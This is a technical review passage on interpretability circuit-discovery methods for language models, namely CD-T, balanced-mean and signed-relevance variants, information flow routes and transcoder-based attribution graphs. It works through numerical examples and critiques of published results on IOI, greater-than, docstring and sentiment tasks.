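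Attention takes several steps. The match between the query and each key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. CD-T applies one rule at each step, where d is the length of a key vector:

| Quantity | Relevant part | Background part |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Linear rule | Linear rule |
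| Attention scores | Relevant key · relevant query / √d | Real score minus relevant part |
| Attention weights | Softmax of the relevant scores | Real weight minus relevant part |
| Weighted sum of values | Relevant weights × relevant values | Real sum minus relevant part |

A final linear layer turns the weighted sum into the head's output.

In the first version of the CD-T paper, *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) split only the value vectors and multiplied both parts by the model's real attention weights. They considered splitting the weights too, but found that leaving them whole was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

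### Exact sums and conventional shares

Hsu and colleagues say that CD-T's equations, unlike EAP's, involve no approximation. This is true of the sum of the relevant and background parts, because at every step of attention the background part is defined as the real value minus the relevant part. But the sum would be just as exact with a bad rule for the relevant part. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) similarly describes the decomposition in the original method for LSTMs as an approximation that cannot give the exact effect of a word on the prediction.

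CD-T's shares can be compared with the effect of mean ablation, which removes β and leaves only γ. The third row below uses a key with parts 1 and 1 and a query with parts 1 and 2, and ignores the division by √d.

| Operation | True output | CD-T's relevant part | Drop when β is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, β = 2, γ = 1, bias 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| min(x, 2), β = 2, γ = 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
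| Attention score, (1 + 1) × (1 + 2) | 6 | 1 | 4 |

In the linear layer, CD-T attributes two units of bias to the source, although they would be present without it. In the attention score, the product of the relevant parts of the query and key contributes 1, the cross terms contribute 3, and the product of the background parts contributes 2. CD-T assigns the last two to the background, which makes 5 of the 6 units, although removing the source would lower the score to 2.

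Both answers are arithmetically correct. A researcher could put the whole bias in the background, or split the cross terms equally, and the parts would still sum to 6. But even when the arithmetic is exact, a CD-T score does not estimate what patching would do.

The rule for the bias can also fail to preserve the intended ratio when the parts have opposite signs. If γ is −1 instead of 1 in the linear example, the parts become 4 and 0, so the ratio goes from 2 to infinity. Hsu and colleagues recognise that parts with opposite signs can make the calculation unstable over many layers. When the signs differ at some coordinate of a vector, they set one part to zero and give the other the sum. Parts of 5 and −4.9 would become either 0.1 and 0 or 0 and 0.1, and the paper does not specify how to choose between them.

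Layer normalisation also needs a convention, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's spread, which depends on both parts. One option is to calculate the divisor from the complete activation and treat it as a constant. This makes the step linear, but CD-T then leaves out any effect the source has on the divisor.

### Uniform attention

When a source writes at only one position, the rule for attention weights can give every position the same weight, regardless of where the head really attends. Suppose the source is a head's output at an earlier word, and the next head forms its query at the end of the sentence. Nothing relevant has reached the end yet, so the relevant part of the query is zero, and so is every relevant attention score. The softmax of equal scores is uniform, so with two positions, each receives a weight of 0.5.

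For example, let the earlier position have a value of 10, all of it relevant, and let the current position have a value of 0:

| Real attention to the earlier position | Real output | Relevant part, first version | Relevant part, later version | Background part, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 | −4.9 |

The later version gives the same relevant part to a head that attends almost entirely to the source and to one that barely attends to it. This problem should lessen in later layers, once some of the relevant signal has reached the end of the sentence and entered the queries there. It should also matter less when the source is a whole head, which writes at every position. It matters most for circuits made of heads at particular positions, and Hsu and colleagues present finding such circuits quickly as one of CD-T's main advantages.

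This also affects how CD-T treats heads that direct the attention of other heads. In IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads redirect the Name Movers by changing the queries at the end of the sentence. The change in attention comes from multiplying a relevant query by the key at "Mary", which is background because the source has not written there. This product is a cross term, so CD-T counts the shift in attention as background. The first version has the same limitation because it does not split the attention weights.

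Both consequences follow from the printed equations, but the released code may work differently. Readers should check it before relying on CD-T's scores for particular positions or for heads that work by directing attention.

### Searching backwards for heads

The search works backwards from the logits, as ACDC does, but selects heads instead of removing edges. In the first round, where the target is the logits, each head's score is usually the task metric calculated on the relevant part alone. On IOI, this is the relevant part of the "Mary" logit minus the relevant part of the "John" logit.

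In later rounds the targets are the heads that the previous round selected. These have no metric of their own, so CD-T uses the ratio of the two parts:

Relevance of source s to targets T = Σ ‖β‖₁ / ‖γ‖₁, summed over the targets in T

‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of β. If the relevant part at a single target is (1, −3) and the background part is (2, 2), the relevance is 4/4 = 1. A relevant part of (−1, 3) would give the same score, so the ratio measures the size of an influence but not its direction.

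Each round has four steps:

1. For every head before the targets, split its output into mean and deviation, carry both forward and calculate the relevance.
2. Divide each score by the average for its layer, because the numbers can differ greatly in size between layers.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit and prune any whose removal improves the task metric.
4. Stop if the circuit performs well enough or no better than in the last round. Otherwise make the selected heads the new targets.

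As a side effect, the second step makes scores of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.004 in one layer the same as scores of 1, 1 and 4 in another, so a layer that contributes almost nothing can still contain a high-ranking head.

One of the method's strengths is that relevance has no sign, so the search can find heads that lower the logit difference, such as the Negative Name Movers. But the third step prunes heads whose removal improves the metric, so it will tend to remove those same heads. The resulting circuit may perform better on IOI but be less like GPT-2 small. A researcher who wants to explain the model should look at the scores before pruning, as Hsu and colleagues did when they compared circuits of different sizes.

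CD-T also has a cutoff to tune, which sets how many candidates each round keeps. The paper used cutoffs between the top 1 and top 10 per cent and found no rule for choosing one that worked in every case. The size of a relevance score has no clear meaning, and it varied widely between the stages of the paper's IOI analysis.

CD-T takes about one forward pass for each source it tests, and often less, because it can reuse the computation before the source. The first round on GPT-2 small requires 144 such calculations per prompt. Splitting every head by position on a 15-token prompt raises the number to 2,160. EAP scores everything from two forward passes and one backward pass, so it scales better as the units become smaller. One decomposition uses less than three times the memory of an ordinary forward pass.

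### The prompts behind the mean

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three standard tasks: IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. A docstring is the text inside a Python function that explains what the function does. By convention, it lists the function's arguments in order, each after the marker ":param". If a function has the arguments load, size, files and last, and its docstring has already described load and size, the model should write "files" after the next ":param". They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the highest logit among the function's other argument names.

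Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, worked out a circuit for this task by hand in a model without MLPs. They believed they had found most of the mechanism, although their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. One head in the circuit performs different functions at different points in the prompt, and another derives positions from the causal mask, which prevents heads from attending to later tokens.

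In all three tasks, the mean came from corrupted prompts:

| Task | Clean prompts for the search | Prompts behind the mean |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 25, from mixed templates | ABC prompts, with three unrelated names |
| Greater-than | 100 | 100 prompts with no possible ending |
| Docstring | 100 | Prompts with random names in both the function definition and the docstring |

The greater-than prompts contain impossible date ranges because the end year falls in an earlier century than the start year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 16". For each task, the researchers evaluated the circuits on another 100 prompts.

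The original CD-T experiments therefore used corrupted prompts but did not need to match each one to a clean prompt. A set of corrupted prompts is easier to put together than matched pairs, though the prompts may still need a common layout if the activations are averaged separately at each position.

Hsu and colleagues state that CD-T needs no manually crafted examples. A program can produce ABC prompts from a template, but someone still has to decide that three unrelated names are the right contrast for IOI, and that decision affects the result just as it does in a paired method. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes the original means as coming from counterfactual examples and replaces them with averages over clean text. Seth and colleagues classify CD-T as clean-only, which is true of how their library runs it.

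The equations work with any mean, but with a mean over clean IOI prompts, the invented head's deviation would be 6 − 6 = 0 and CD-T would have nothing to carry forward. IBCircuit has the same limitation.

The first version of the paper did average over ordinary inputs. Hsu and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to read pathology reports on prostate cancer and predict the primary Gleason score, a grade for the tumour's most common growth pattern. They averaged each component's activations over 500 reports. Because the grade differs between reports, the average blurs it, and a report's deviation from the average still carries it. Averaging over clean prompts is reasonable for tasks like this, where the information that determines the answer varies across the dataset, whereas in IOI every prompt repeats a name.

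That experiment gave a circuit of 30 heads at particular positions, which recovered 46.0 per cent of the full model's score for the correct grade. A circuit from path patching recovered 41.9 per cent, and random circuits about 1 per cent. The path-patching circuit had only 18 heads, so the small difference in recovery may come from the circuits' sizes. The difference in speed is clearer. Building one level of the circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T and 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching, because path patching needs two runs of the model for every source and CD-T needs one.

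Another test replaced the corrupted mean with zero. This lowered faithfulness on greater-than and docstring but left it about the same on IOI. The description suggests that the search itself used zero as γ. If so, this version needed only clean prompts, and the corrupted mean may have added little, at least on IOI. Setting γ to zero makes the head's whole output relevant. This keeps a constant signal visible, along with everything else the head does on every prompt.

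### Agreement with the manual circuits

CD-T's main result is an average ROC AUC of 97 per cent for recovering the heads of the three manual circuits. This measure is 100 per cent if every manual head ranks above every other head, and 50 per cent for a random ranking. EAP ran about as fast as CD-T but scored slightly lower on IOI and greater-than. ACDC often took hours where CD-T took seconds, and did no better on any of the tasks. All three methods operated on nodes. The comparison left out EAP-IG because Hanna and colleagues had found it performed much like EAP on these tasks.

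Hsu and colleagues attribute the higher score to heads that other methods tend to miss, such as the Negative and Backup Name Movers. The published list of manual IOI heads seems to contain a mistake. It includes head 0 in layer 11, but the Negative Name Mover in that layer is head 10, as their own analysis confirms. If the code contains the same error, the IOI score is slightly off. Seth and colleagues later ran CD-T with a different implementation and found none of the manual IOI heads among its top components.

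They also traced the IOI circuit step by step, counting layers and heads from zero:

| Target of the search | Manual heads with high relevance | Differences from the manual circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | All 3 Name Movers, both Negative Name Movers, 3 of 8 Backup Name Movers | – |
| Name Movers | 3 of 4 S-Inhibition Heads | Some other heads also scored high |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 3 of 4 Induction Heads, 1 Duplicate Token Head | Head 5.10 appeared instead of Induction Head 6.9 |
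| Induction Heads, sources at the second "John" | Duplicate Token Head 3.0 | Its score mostly drowned out the other Duplicate Token Heads |
| Induction Heads, sources just after the first "John" | Both Previous Token Heads | Several other heads also scored high |

The agreement is good, but the researchers took the position to search at each step from the manual analysis. The table therefore shows that CD-T picks out sensible heads when the position is already known. Uniform attention would do little harm in such a test, because giving every source at the second "John" the same weight doesn't change their ranking. It would do more harm in a search that also had to find the right position.

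It is harder to explain why CD-T found three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, because their effect on the Name Movers' attention counts as background under the printed equations. A Name Mover also attends a little to the end of the sentence, where it reads the values that the S-Inhibition Heads have written. CD-T may have found the heads through these values rather than through their main effect, which is on attention. Alternatively, the code may split the attention weights differently from the printed equations.

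### Faithfulness and random circuits

Hsu and colleagues also measured faithfulness by adding heads in order of importance and replacing the other heads' activations with corrupted ones. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. The manual circuits were more faithful than either method's circuits of the same size, which suggests that both methods still rank some heads badly.

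Another test compared CD-T's most faithful circuits with random ones:

| Task | Unit | Share of nodes in CD-T's circuit | Largest random circuits it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Head at one position | 0.4% | About 60% of nodes |
| Greater-than | Whole head | 5.5% | About 60% of nodes |
| Docstring | Whole head | 31.3% | About 80% of nodes |

On a 15-token prompt, 0.4 per cent of the nodes is about nine heads at single positions. The greater-than circuit has about eight heads.

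The paper's abstract describes its circuits as 80 per cent more faithful than random ones, but the test was whether a CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80 per cent of the random circuits of a given size. The researchers repeated the sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits for each size, beating eight of them is compatible with a true rate from 44 to 97 per cent. The comparison with random circuits many times larger is still informative, because a random circuit with 60 per cent of the nodes will include many of the important heads. The test is mainly useful for ruling out luck, since a circuit can pass it and still omit much of the mechanism.

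On greater-than, keeping only the CD-T heads preserved most of GPT-2 small's performance:

| Components kept | Probability difference | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Manual heads and all MLPs | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| Manual heads and a few MLPs | 0.727 | – |
| CD-T heads and all MLPs | 0.761 | 98.1% |

The fair comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which are almost equal. CD-T never removes an MLP, so we can learn little from its result about the MLPs that contribute heavily to this task. Hsu and colleagues point out that this means their circuit is not directly comparable with the original manual one. They see no obstacle in principle to including MLPs but leave this to future work.

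They also report a score of −2.095 for greater-than with all the attention heads ablated. This is impossible, because the score is a difference between two probabilities and cannot fall below −1. The same number appears in the docstring results, so it was probably copied from there. The error matters because this score is the baseline for faithfulness. A baseline of −2.095 would give the CD-T circuit a faithfulness of 0.98, while a baseline in the expected range of −1 to 0 gives 0.97 to 0.93. The circuit is still fairly faithful, but slightly less so than the printed numbers would make it.

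The docstring results are weaker. The model completes only 60 to 65 per cent of the prompts correctly, so the researchers kept only the ones it gets right. The full model therefore scores 100 per cent in the table. The augmented manual circuit includes three extra heads that Heimersheim and Janiak found helpful. The last column gives the result of applying the faithfulness formula to the published scores.

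| Circuit | Logit difference | Correct guesses | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.661 | 100% | 1.00 |
| All heads ablated | −2.095 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Manual, 8 heads | 2.884 | 54% | 0.87 |
| Augmented manual, 11 heads | 3.524 | 66% | 0.98 |
| CD-T | 3.235 | 57% | 0.93 |

The published CD-T circuit has ten entries, but one head appears twice, so it contains nine distinct heads. Eight of the nine are in the augmented manual circuit, and five are in the original manual circuit.

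The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.93 but gives the wrong name on 43 per cent of the prompts that the full model gets right. The average logit difference can stay high if the circuit strongly favours the right name on some prompts and narrowly favours the wrong one on others. The augmented manual circuit also combines a high faithfulness, 0.98, with a high error rate, 34 per cent. Even a circuit with more than a quarter of the model's 32 heads fails to reproduce many of the model's answers.

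## CD-T on natural text without corrupted prompts

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T only on tasks built from templates, so a program can write the corrupted prompts used to compute the mean. Ordinary text is harder to corrupt. In one Indonesian comment, for example, a customer is disappointed with a phone provider, annoyed, angry and leaving because of the bad signal. Reversing the sentiment would mean changing most of the content words, and it isn't clear what a neutral version would look like. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues therefore changed CD-T in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* to find a sentiment circuit from labelled clean texts alone.

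Nur'aini and colleagues had two instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, label texts as positive, negative or neutral. The texts come from *NusaX*, a dataset for which Winata, Aji and colleagues (2022) had bilingual speakers translate 1,000 Indonesian comments and reviews into ten local languages and English. Nur'aini and colleagues searched for the circuit on Indonesian texts and then tested it on Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau as well.

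### Balancing the mean

Nur'aini and colleagues' first change to CD-T is to average each head's output over clean Indonesian texts, with equal numbers from each class. CD-T uses this average as the head's background.

A two-class example shows why the numbers should be equal. Suppose a head outputs 7 on every positive text and 3 on every negative one. Its output is then a constant 5 plus a class signal of +2 or −2.

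| Texts behind the mean | Background | Deviation on a positive text | Deviation on a negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half positive, half negative | 5.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 80% positive | 6.2 | +0.8 | −3.2 |
| All positive | 7.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

In the second row, the background includes 1.2 units of the signal for "positive", so the head seems to do little on positive texts and a lot on negative ones. If 80 per cent of the texts in the search are also positive, the average size of the head's deviation is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 1.28, and the search may leave the head out of the circuit. With the balanced mean, the deviation has size 2 on every text.

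The imbalance in NusaX is much milder. Winata and colleagues list 192 negative, 119 neutral and 189 positive texts in the training set. If a head outputs 3 on neutral texts and 0 on the others, its plain mean is 0.71 and its balanced mean is 1. Its deviation on neutral texts is then 2.29 from the plain mean and 2 from the balanced mean, so balancing probably matters less here than it would for a rare class.

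Some evidence on rare classes comes from SHAP, a method that explains a prediction by dividing its difference from an average prediction among the input variables. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2022) applied SHAP to a neural network that predicts which hospital patients will die. Only 8.8 per cent of the patients died. When the average came from a sample with the same proportion of deaths, some patients' scores contradicted the overall pattern, for example on the effect of age. Most of these anomalies disappeared when half the sample consisted of patients who had died. Liu and colleagues identified the anomalies by eye on a plot, and SHAP attributes predictions to inputs, not to attention heads, but the average has the same function in SHAP and CD-T.

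Balancing doesn't recover the constant part, which stays in the background in all three rows of the example. CD-T would therefore still miss a head that only responds to the instruction "Classify the sentiment of the following text". Balancing also doesn't guarantee a neutral background. If the constant 5 favours the answer "positive", replacing the head's output with the balanced mean will still push the model towards that answer.

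### Giving relevance a sign

The deviation from a balanced mean reflects much more than sentiment. A complaint about a phone provider differs from the average text in topic, length and vocabulary, and the heads that respond to these will have large deviations. A matched pair would cancel most of these differences, because both prompts would be about the same provider. The second change to CD-T removes some of their effect by counting only the part of a contribution that favours the correct label.

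At the logits, a head's relevance is its contribution to the correct label's logit minus its average contribution to the logits of the other labels. Hsu and colleagues already used a signed score for this first round, but left signed scores for later rounds to future work.

Nur'aini and colleagues extend the sign to these internal targets. The matrix that turns the residual stream into logits has one vector for each token, so they take the vector for the correct label and subtract the average of the vectors for the other labels. This gives a direction v. If β is the source head's contribution at the target, then

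Relevance = (β · v) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and three heads have equal backgrounds:

| Head | Contribution β | Unsigned size | Signed relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 7 | 5 |
| B | (−6, −8) | 14 | −10 |
| C | (8, −6) | 14 | 0 |

The unsigned score ranks A last, although A is the only head that supports the correct label. B opposes that label, and C does something unrelated, such as indicating the topic.

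An earlier version of the study compared the two scores directly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 0.5 billion parameters. With the signed score, faithfulness rose steadily as the search went further back through the model, but with the unsigned score it fluctuated and was lower in the deeper searches. The unsigned score also selected mostly heads in the first three layers, whereas the signed score selected more heads in layers 3 to 15. Early heads respond strongly to individual words, so this fits the idea that the sign filters out differences in vocabulary.

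The filter excludes heads that lower the correct answer's logit, so the resulting circuit describes the model less accurately if the model normally uses such heads. It can also miss heads whose useful output doesn't point towards the label's logit. The S-Inhibition Heads in IOI help by changing where later heads attend, and their output doesn't have to point towards "Mary". A head that did similar work for sentiment could have a relevance near zero. And if most texts about phone providers are complaints, a head that detects the topic may support the label "negative" and pass the filter, even though it doesn't detect sentiment.

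### Keeping and removing the circuit

The researchers searched backwards from the logits, then pruned the heads with the lowest relevance. Across four random seeds, this left an average of 62.8 of the 512 heads in the 1B model and 52.5 of the 672 in the 3B model.

They then used separate validation texts to test both keeping and removing the circuit, with means as the replacement values. Each control set had as many heads as the circuit. The table gives the Indonesian results as percentages of the full model's accuracy.

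| Heads | 1B: accuracy kept | 1B: lost on removal | 3B: accuracy kept | 3B: lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 81 | 53 | 73 | 54 |
| Negative relevance | 39 | 4 | 35 | 31 |
| Relevance near zero | 41 | 2 | 38 | 10 |
| Random, outside the circuit | 43 | 14 | 38 | 4 |

The circuit does much better than the controls on both tests. The comparison somewhat favours the circuit, because it was pruned to raise these same two scores and the controls were not, but pruning alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. In the 3B model, removing the heads with negative relevance unexpectedly caused a 31 per cent loss. According to their scores, these heads work against the correct label, so removing them should have helped. Some of them evidently do something useful that the score doesn't capture.

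The percentages for accuracy kept are harder to interpret, because they don't subtract a baseline. The validation set has 38 negative, 24 neutral and 38 positive texts, so a model that always answered "negative" would be right 38 per cent of the time. We can recover the accuracies themselves from the published percentages, since each one is a count of correct answers on 100 texts, averaged over the four seeds:

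| Language | 1B: full model | 1B: circuit only | 1B: circuit removed | 3B: full model | 3B: circuit only | 3B: circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71 | 57.5 | 33.5 | 64 | 47.0 | 29.5 |
| Acehnese | 58 | 51.3 | 36.0 | 46 | 46.8 | 35.3 |
| Buginese | 49 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 45 | 44.8 | 40.8 |
| Javanese | 60 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 50 | 44.8 | 35.0 |
| Minangkabau | 58 | 52.8 | 37.8 | 51 | 46.3 | 34.3 |

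Removing the circuit leaves both models at about the level of guessing in every language, which is stronger evidence than the published percentages suggest. In Buginese, for example, the 1B model loses only 17 per cent of its accuracy because it was only a little better than guessing to begin with.

Keeping only the circuit gives weaker results. The circuit's faithfulness on Indonesian is 0.59 in the 1B model and 0.35 in the 3B model, using the usual formula with a baseline of 38 per cent. The published score for the 3B circuit rises from 73 per cent on Indonesian to 102 per cent on Acehnese because the full model does worse on Acehnese. The circuit classifies about 47 per cent of the texts correctly in both languages.

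The random heads used as controls in the 1B model kept 43 per cent of its accuracy on Indonesian, which means they classified about 31 per cent of the texts correctly. Guessing is enough to explain most of this performance, though Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that the controls retain some of it because the model has redundant heads.

### Zero ablation and a second task

Both tests insert the same kind of mean that CD-T uses in its search, so they can't reveal a constant signal that the search has missed. The researchers repeated them with zeros. In the 1B model, the circuit still had the best average on both tests, though random heads came closer to it in accuracy kept. In the 3B model, the average results over the five languages were mixed:

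| Heads in the 3B model | Accuracy kept (%) | Lost on removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 64 | 16 |
| Negative relevance | 52 | 9 |
| Relevance near zero | 70 | 6 |
| Random, outside the circuit | 52 | −2 |

The heads with relevance near zero kept more accuracy than the circuit in all four local languages, but not in Indonesian. Zeroing more than 600 heads takes a model far from its normal state, so the left column may partly reflect which heads happen to still work in that state. Removing about 50 heads changes the model less, and at that scale removing the circuit has the largest effect whether heads are replaced with zeros or means. The evidence that the circuit matters to the model is therefore more robust than the evidence that it is sufficient.

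The results were weaker on XNLI, a multilingual dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1B Llama model and Qwen2.5-0.5B performed near chance on this task, so Nur'aini and colleagues trained both on 250 English examples. They then used English text to find circuits in the trained models and tested those circuits in five languages. The table shows results for three of these languages. The number before the slash is the percentage of accuracy the circuit keeps, and the number after it is the percentage lost when the circuit is removed.

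| Model and language | Circuit | Random heads outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 52 / 44 | 45 / 33 |
| Qwen, Thai | 67 / 30 | 69 / 28 |
| Llama, English | 78 / 50 | 68 / 21 |
| Llama, Spanish | 68 / 33 | 70 / 28 |
| Llama, Thai | 69 / 23 | 65 / 31 |

On English, the circuits still did better than all the controls, but neither can do much of the task by itself. After training, Qwen was right on about 74 per cent of the English test examples and Llama on only 47 per cent, while guessing among three labels gives about 33 per cent. Qwen's circuit score of 52 per cent therefore corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 39 per cent, and Llama's 78 per cent to roughly 37 per cent. In the other languages the circuits' advantage was inconsistent, and in Thai, removing random heads from Llama did more damage than removing the circuit.

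### Fine-tuning as a test of the circuit

The researchers wanted the circuit mainly to guide fine-tuning. They trained only the circuit's heads and the layer normalisation parameters on 25 to 100 examples in a local language, and did the same with each control set. If only the circuit's heads could learn the task in a new language, training other heads should have failed.

Training the circuit worked about as well as training other heads. In the 1B model, average accuracy in the four local languages rose from 49.8 per cent before training to 54.4 per cent after training the circuit, 53.6 per cent after training random heads outside it and 53.2 per cent after training the heads of negative relevance. In the 3B model, training the heads of negative relevance gave 59.7 per cent, against 58.7 per cent for each of the other two methods. Layer normalisation can't explain the similar results, because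 training it alone in the 1B model gave only 50.7 per cent.

Training random heads also preserved accuracy on Indonesian slightly better than training the circuit did. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that the model can learn a new language either by changing the existing mechanism or by using heads outside it. If so, successful fine-tuning is poor evidence that a set of heads is the circuit, and the removal tests are more informative.

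### What takes the place of the pairs

This version of CD-T needs no corrupted sentences, but it does need a label for every text, both to balance the mean and to determine which direction counts as correct. The possible answers must also form a small set, because relevance compares the correct label with all the others. Classification meets this condition, but continuing a story does not. IBCircuit needs neither labels nor a fixed set of answers.

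The search also uses only texts that the model classifies correctly, so the model has to be reasonably good at the task. In earlier experiments with Qwen, training on 50 English XNLI examples left the model too weak, and later fine-tuning of the circuit was unreliable. Training the model before the search solves this problem, but the circuit then describes the trained model instead of the original one.

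Small samples cause another problem. In the earlier version, the researchers sometimes took the texts for the mean and the search from examples they had not trained the model on. When they did, relevance scores were much lower, and with one of the four seeds the top head in the first round was in the model's first layer instead of its last. Some of the signal in these experiments may therefore depend on using texts the model has already seen.

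Nur'aini and colleagues did not run a paired method on the same data, so their results can't show whether a balanced mean finds a better or worse circuit than matched corrupted prompts. They could have made a limited comparison using the 200 pairs of Indonesian texts with opposite sentiment that they built to test the fine-tuned models. In one pair, only a single word differs, changing the tastiest soup in a district to the worst, while in others most of the text differs. They could have run EAP-IG on the pairs that match token for token and CD-T on the clean text from each of those pairs, then tested circuits of equal size on other texts. None of the 200 pairs includes a neutral text, so the comparison would cover only two of the three labels.

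## Information flow routes and attribution graphs: circuits from single prompts

CD-T and IBCircuit don't need matched pairs, but both compare a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. Information flow routes and attribution graphs need only a single prompt. They trace how the model arrived at its output on that prompt, in effect comparing each contribution with zero. They therefore pick up whatever helped produce the output, including computation that a comparison with a corrupted prompt would cancel out.

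### Scoring contributions by closeness

The residual stream is a sum, and Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score each term by how close it is to that sum. If a vector y is the sum of several terms, and z is one of them, then

Proximity of z = ‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, or 0 if this is negative

Importance of z = proximity of z / total proximity of all the terms

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries, which is also y's distance from the zero vector. Proximity is therefore how much closer the term is to the sum than the zero vector is.

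Suppose a layer has two heads, and the stream after the layer is (5, 4), which has length 9:

| Term | Vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (4, 2) | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Head A | (3, 1) | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Head B | (−2, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0.0 |

Head B's output is further from the sum than zero is, so its importance is 0, even though removing it would change the sum to (7, 3). The method can therefore miss a component that mainly cancels other components' outputs. The score doesn't depend on the correct answer, so the method needs no labels, but a high score doesn't mean that a component favours that answer.

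The search starts from the stream at the last position after the last layer. It keeps every term whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.03 or 0.04 in the experiments on GPT-2 small), moves to the vectors those terms came from, and repeats. In the example it would keep the earlier stream and Head A. An MLP counts as one term, but the method splits a head's output by the position it came from, so the graph shows which words supplied the information. The split treats the head's attention weights as constants, and the graph therefore doesn't explain why the head attended to those words.

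The threshold applies to one step at a time. If a head has an importance of 0.05 in one vector, and that vector has an importance of 0.05 in the next, the search keeps both edges even though the product is only 0.0025. It therefore keeps more components far from the output than it would if the threshold applied to the product.

### Comparing the routes with patching

On IOI in GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita recorded how often each head appeared in the routes. Most of the frequent heads belong to the manual circuit, but several heads outside it appeared on nearly every prompt. They then traced ABC prompts, in which no name repeats, and subtracted those frequencies from the IOI frequencies. The extra heads disappeared, which suggests that they do general work needed for both kinds of prompt. Previous Token Heads were also important on both, although they are part of the manual circuit. Because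 this comparison uses frequencies, the two sets of prompts don't have to match token for token.

On the greater-than task, the heads that were important on clean prompts were, surprisingly, just as important on the usual corrupted prompts, where the start year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita argue that a start year of 1701 still calls for a greater-than comparison, because 1700 would be wrong. When they used start years ending in 00 instead, the greater-than heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because its result depends on which contrast the researcher chooses.

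This is a good example of how patching can miss a computation that both prompts share, but it doesn't contradict the manual circuit, although they suggest it does. The routes show that a head is active, while patching tests whether the difference between its outputs on the two prompts matters. A head can write an equally large vector on both prompts but pass on a different year in each. Its frequency in the routes would then stay the same, but patching it would still change the model's output.

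Finding information flow routes took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, but the speed advantage over faster paired methods such as EAP is smaller. The main evidence for the routes is their overlap with manually identified circuits, which doesn't establish that they reproduce the model's behaviour. The MIB benchmark later included the method in its comparison of circuits.

Information flow routes can also be averaged over ordinary text, without designing a task. In Llama 2-7B, heads that attend to the previous token were among the most important in their layers. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text. Comparing averages across different kinds of text is therefore another way to separate general components from specialised ones, without pairing prompts.

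### Replacing MLPs with sparse features

A whole head or MLP is a coarse unit, because it does different things on different text. Individual neurons are often no easier to interpret, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. They train it to minimise

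Loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ × sum of feature activations

where x is the MLP's input. The first part makes the transcoder imitate the MLP's output, and the second keeps most units at zero.

Each unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector that determines how strongly it responds to the input and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. One feature in GPT-2 small responds most strongly to word pieces such as "kowski" and "chenko", so it seems to detect Polish and similar surnames. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combines transcoders with sparse autoencoders, a related technique that reconstructs activations instead of imitating a layer, and applies both to IOI and two other tasks.

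Attribution graphs extend this approach. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens paths through the graph when a model repeats or amplifies the same information over several layers. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

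### Why the effects are linear

With the MLPs replaced, only the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation are still nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues run the model on the prompt, record both and hold them constant. What is left between two features consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so

Effect of source s on target t = activation of s × w

where w is a fixed weight for this prompt. It adds up every route from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream.

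For example, suppose a feature on an earlier word has an activation of 4, and a head at the last position gives that word an attention weight of 0.5. After the head's matrices transform the feature's decoder vector, its dot product with the target's encoder vector is 1.2, and normalisation divides by 2. Then w = 0.5 × 1.2 / 2 = 0.3, and the effect is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Halving the source's activation would halve the effect to 0.6. The total input to a target feature is the sum of all such effects, and the only nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether the target becomes active.

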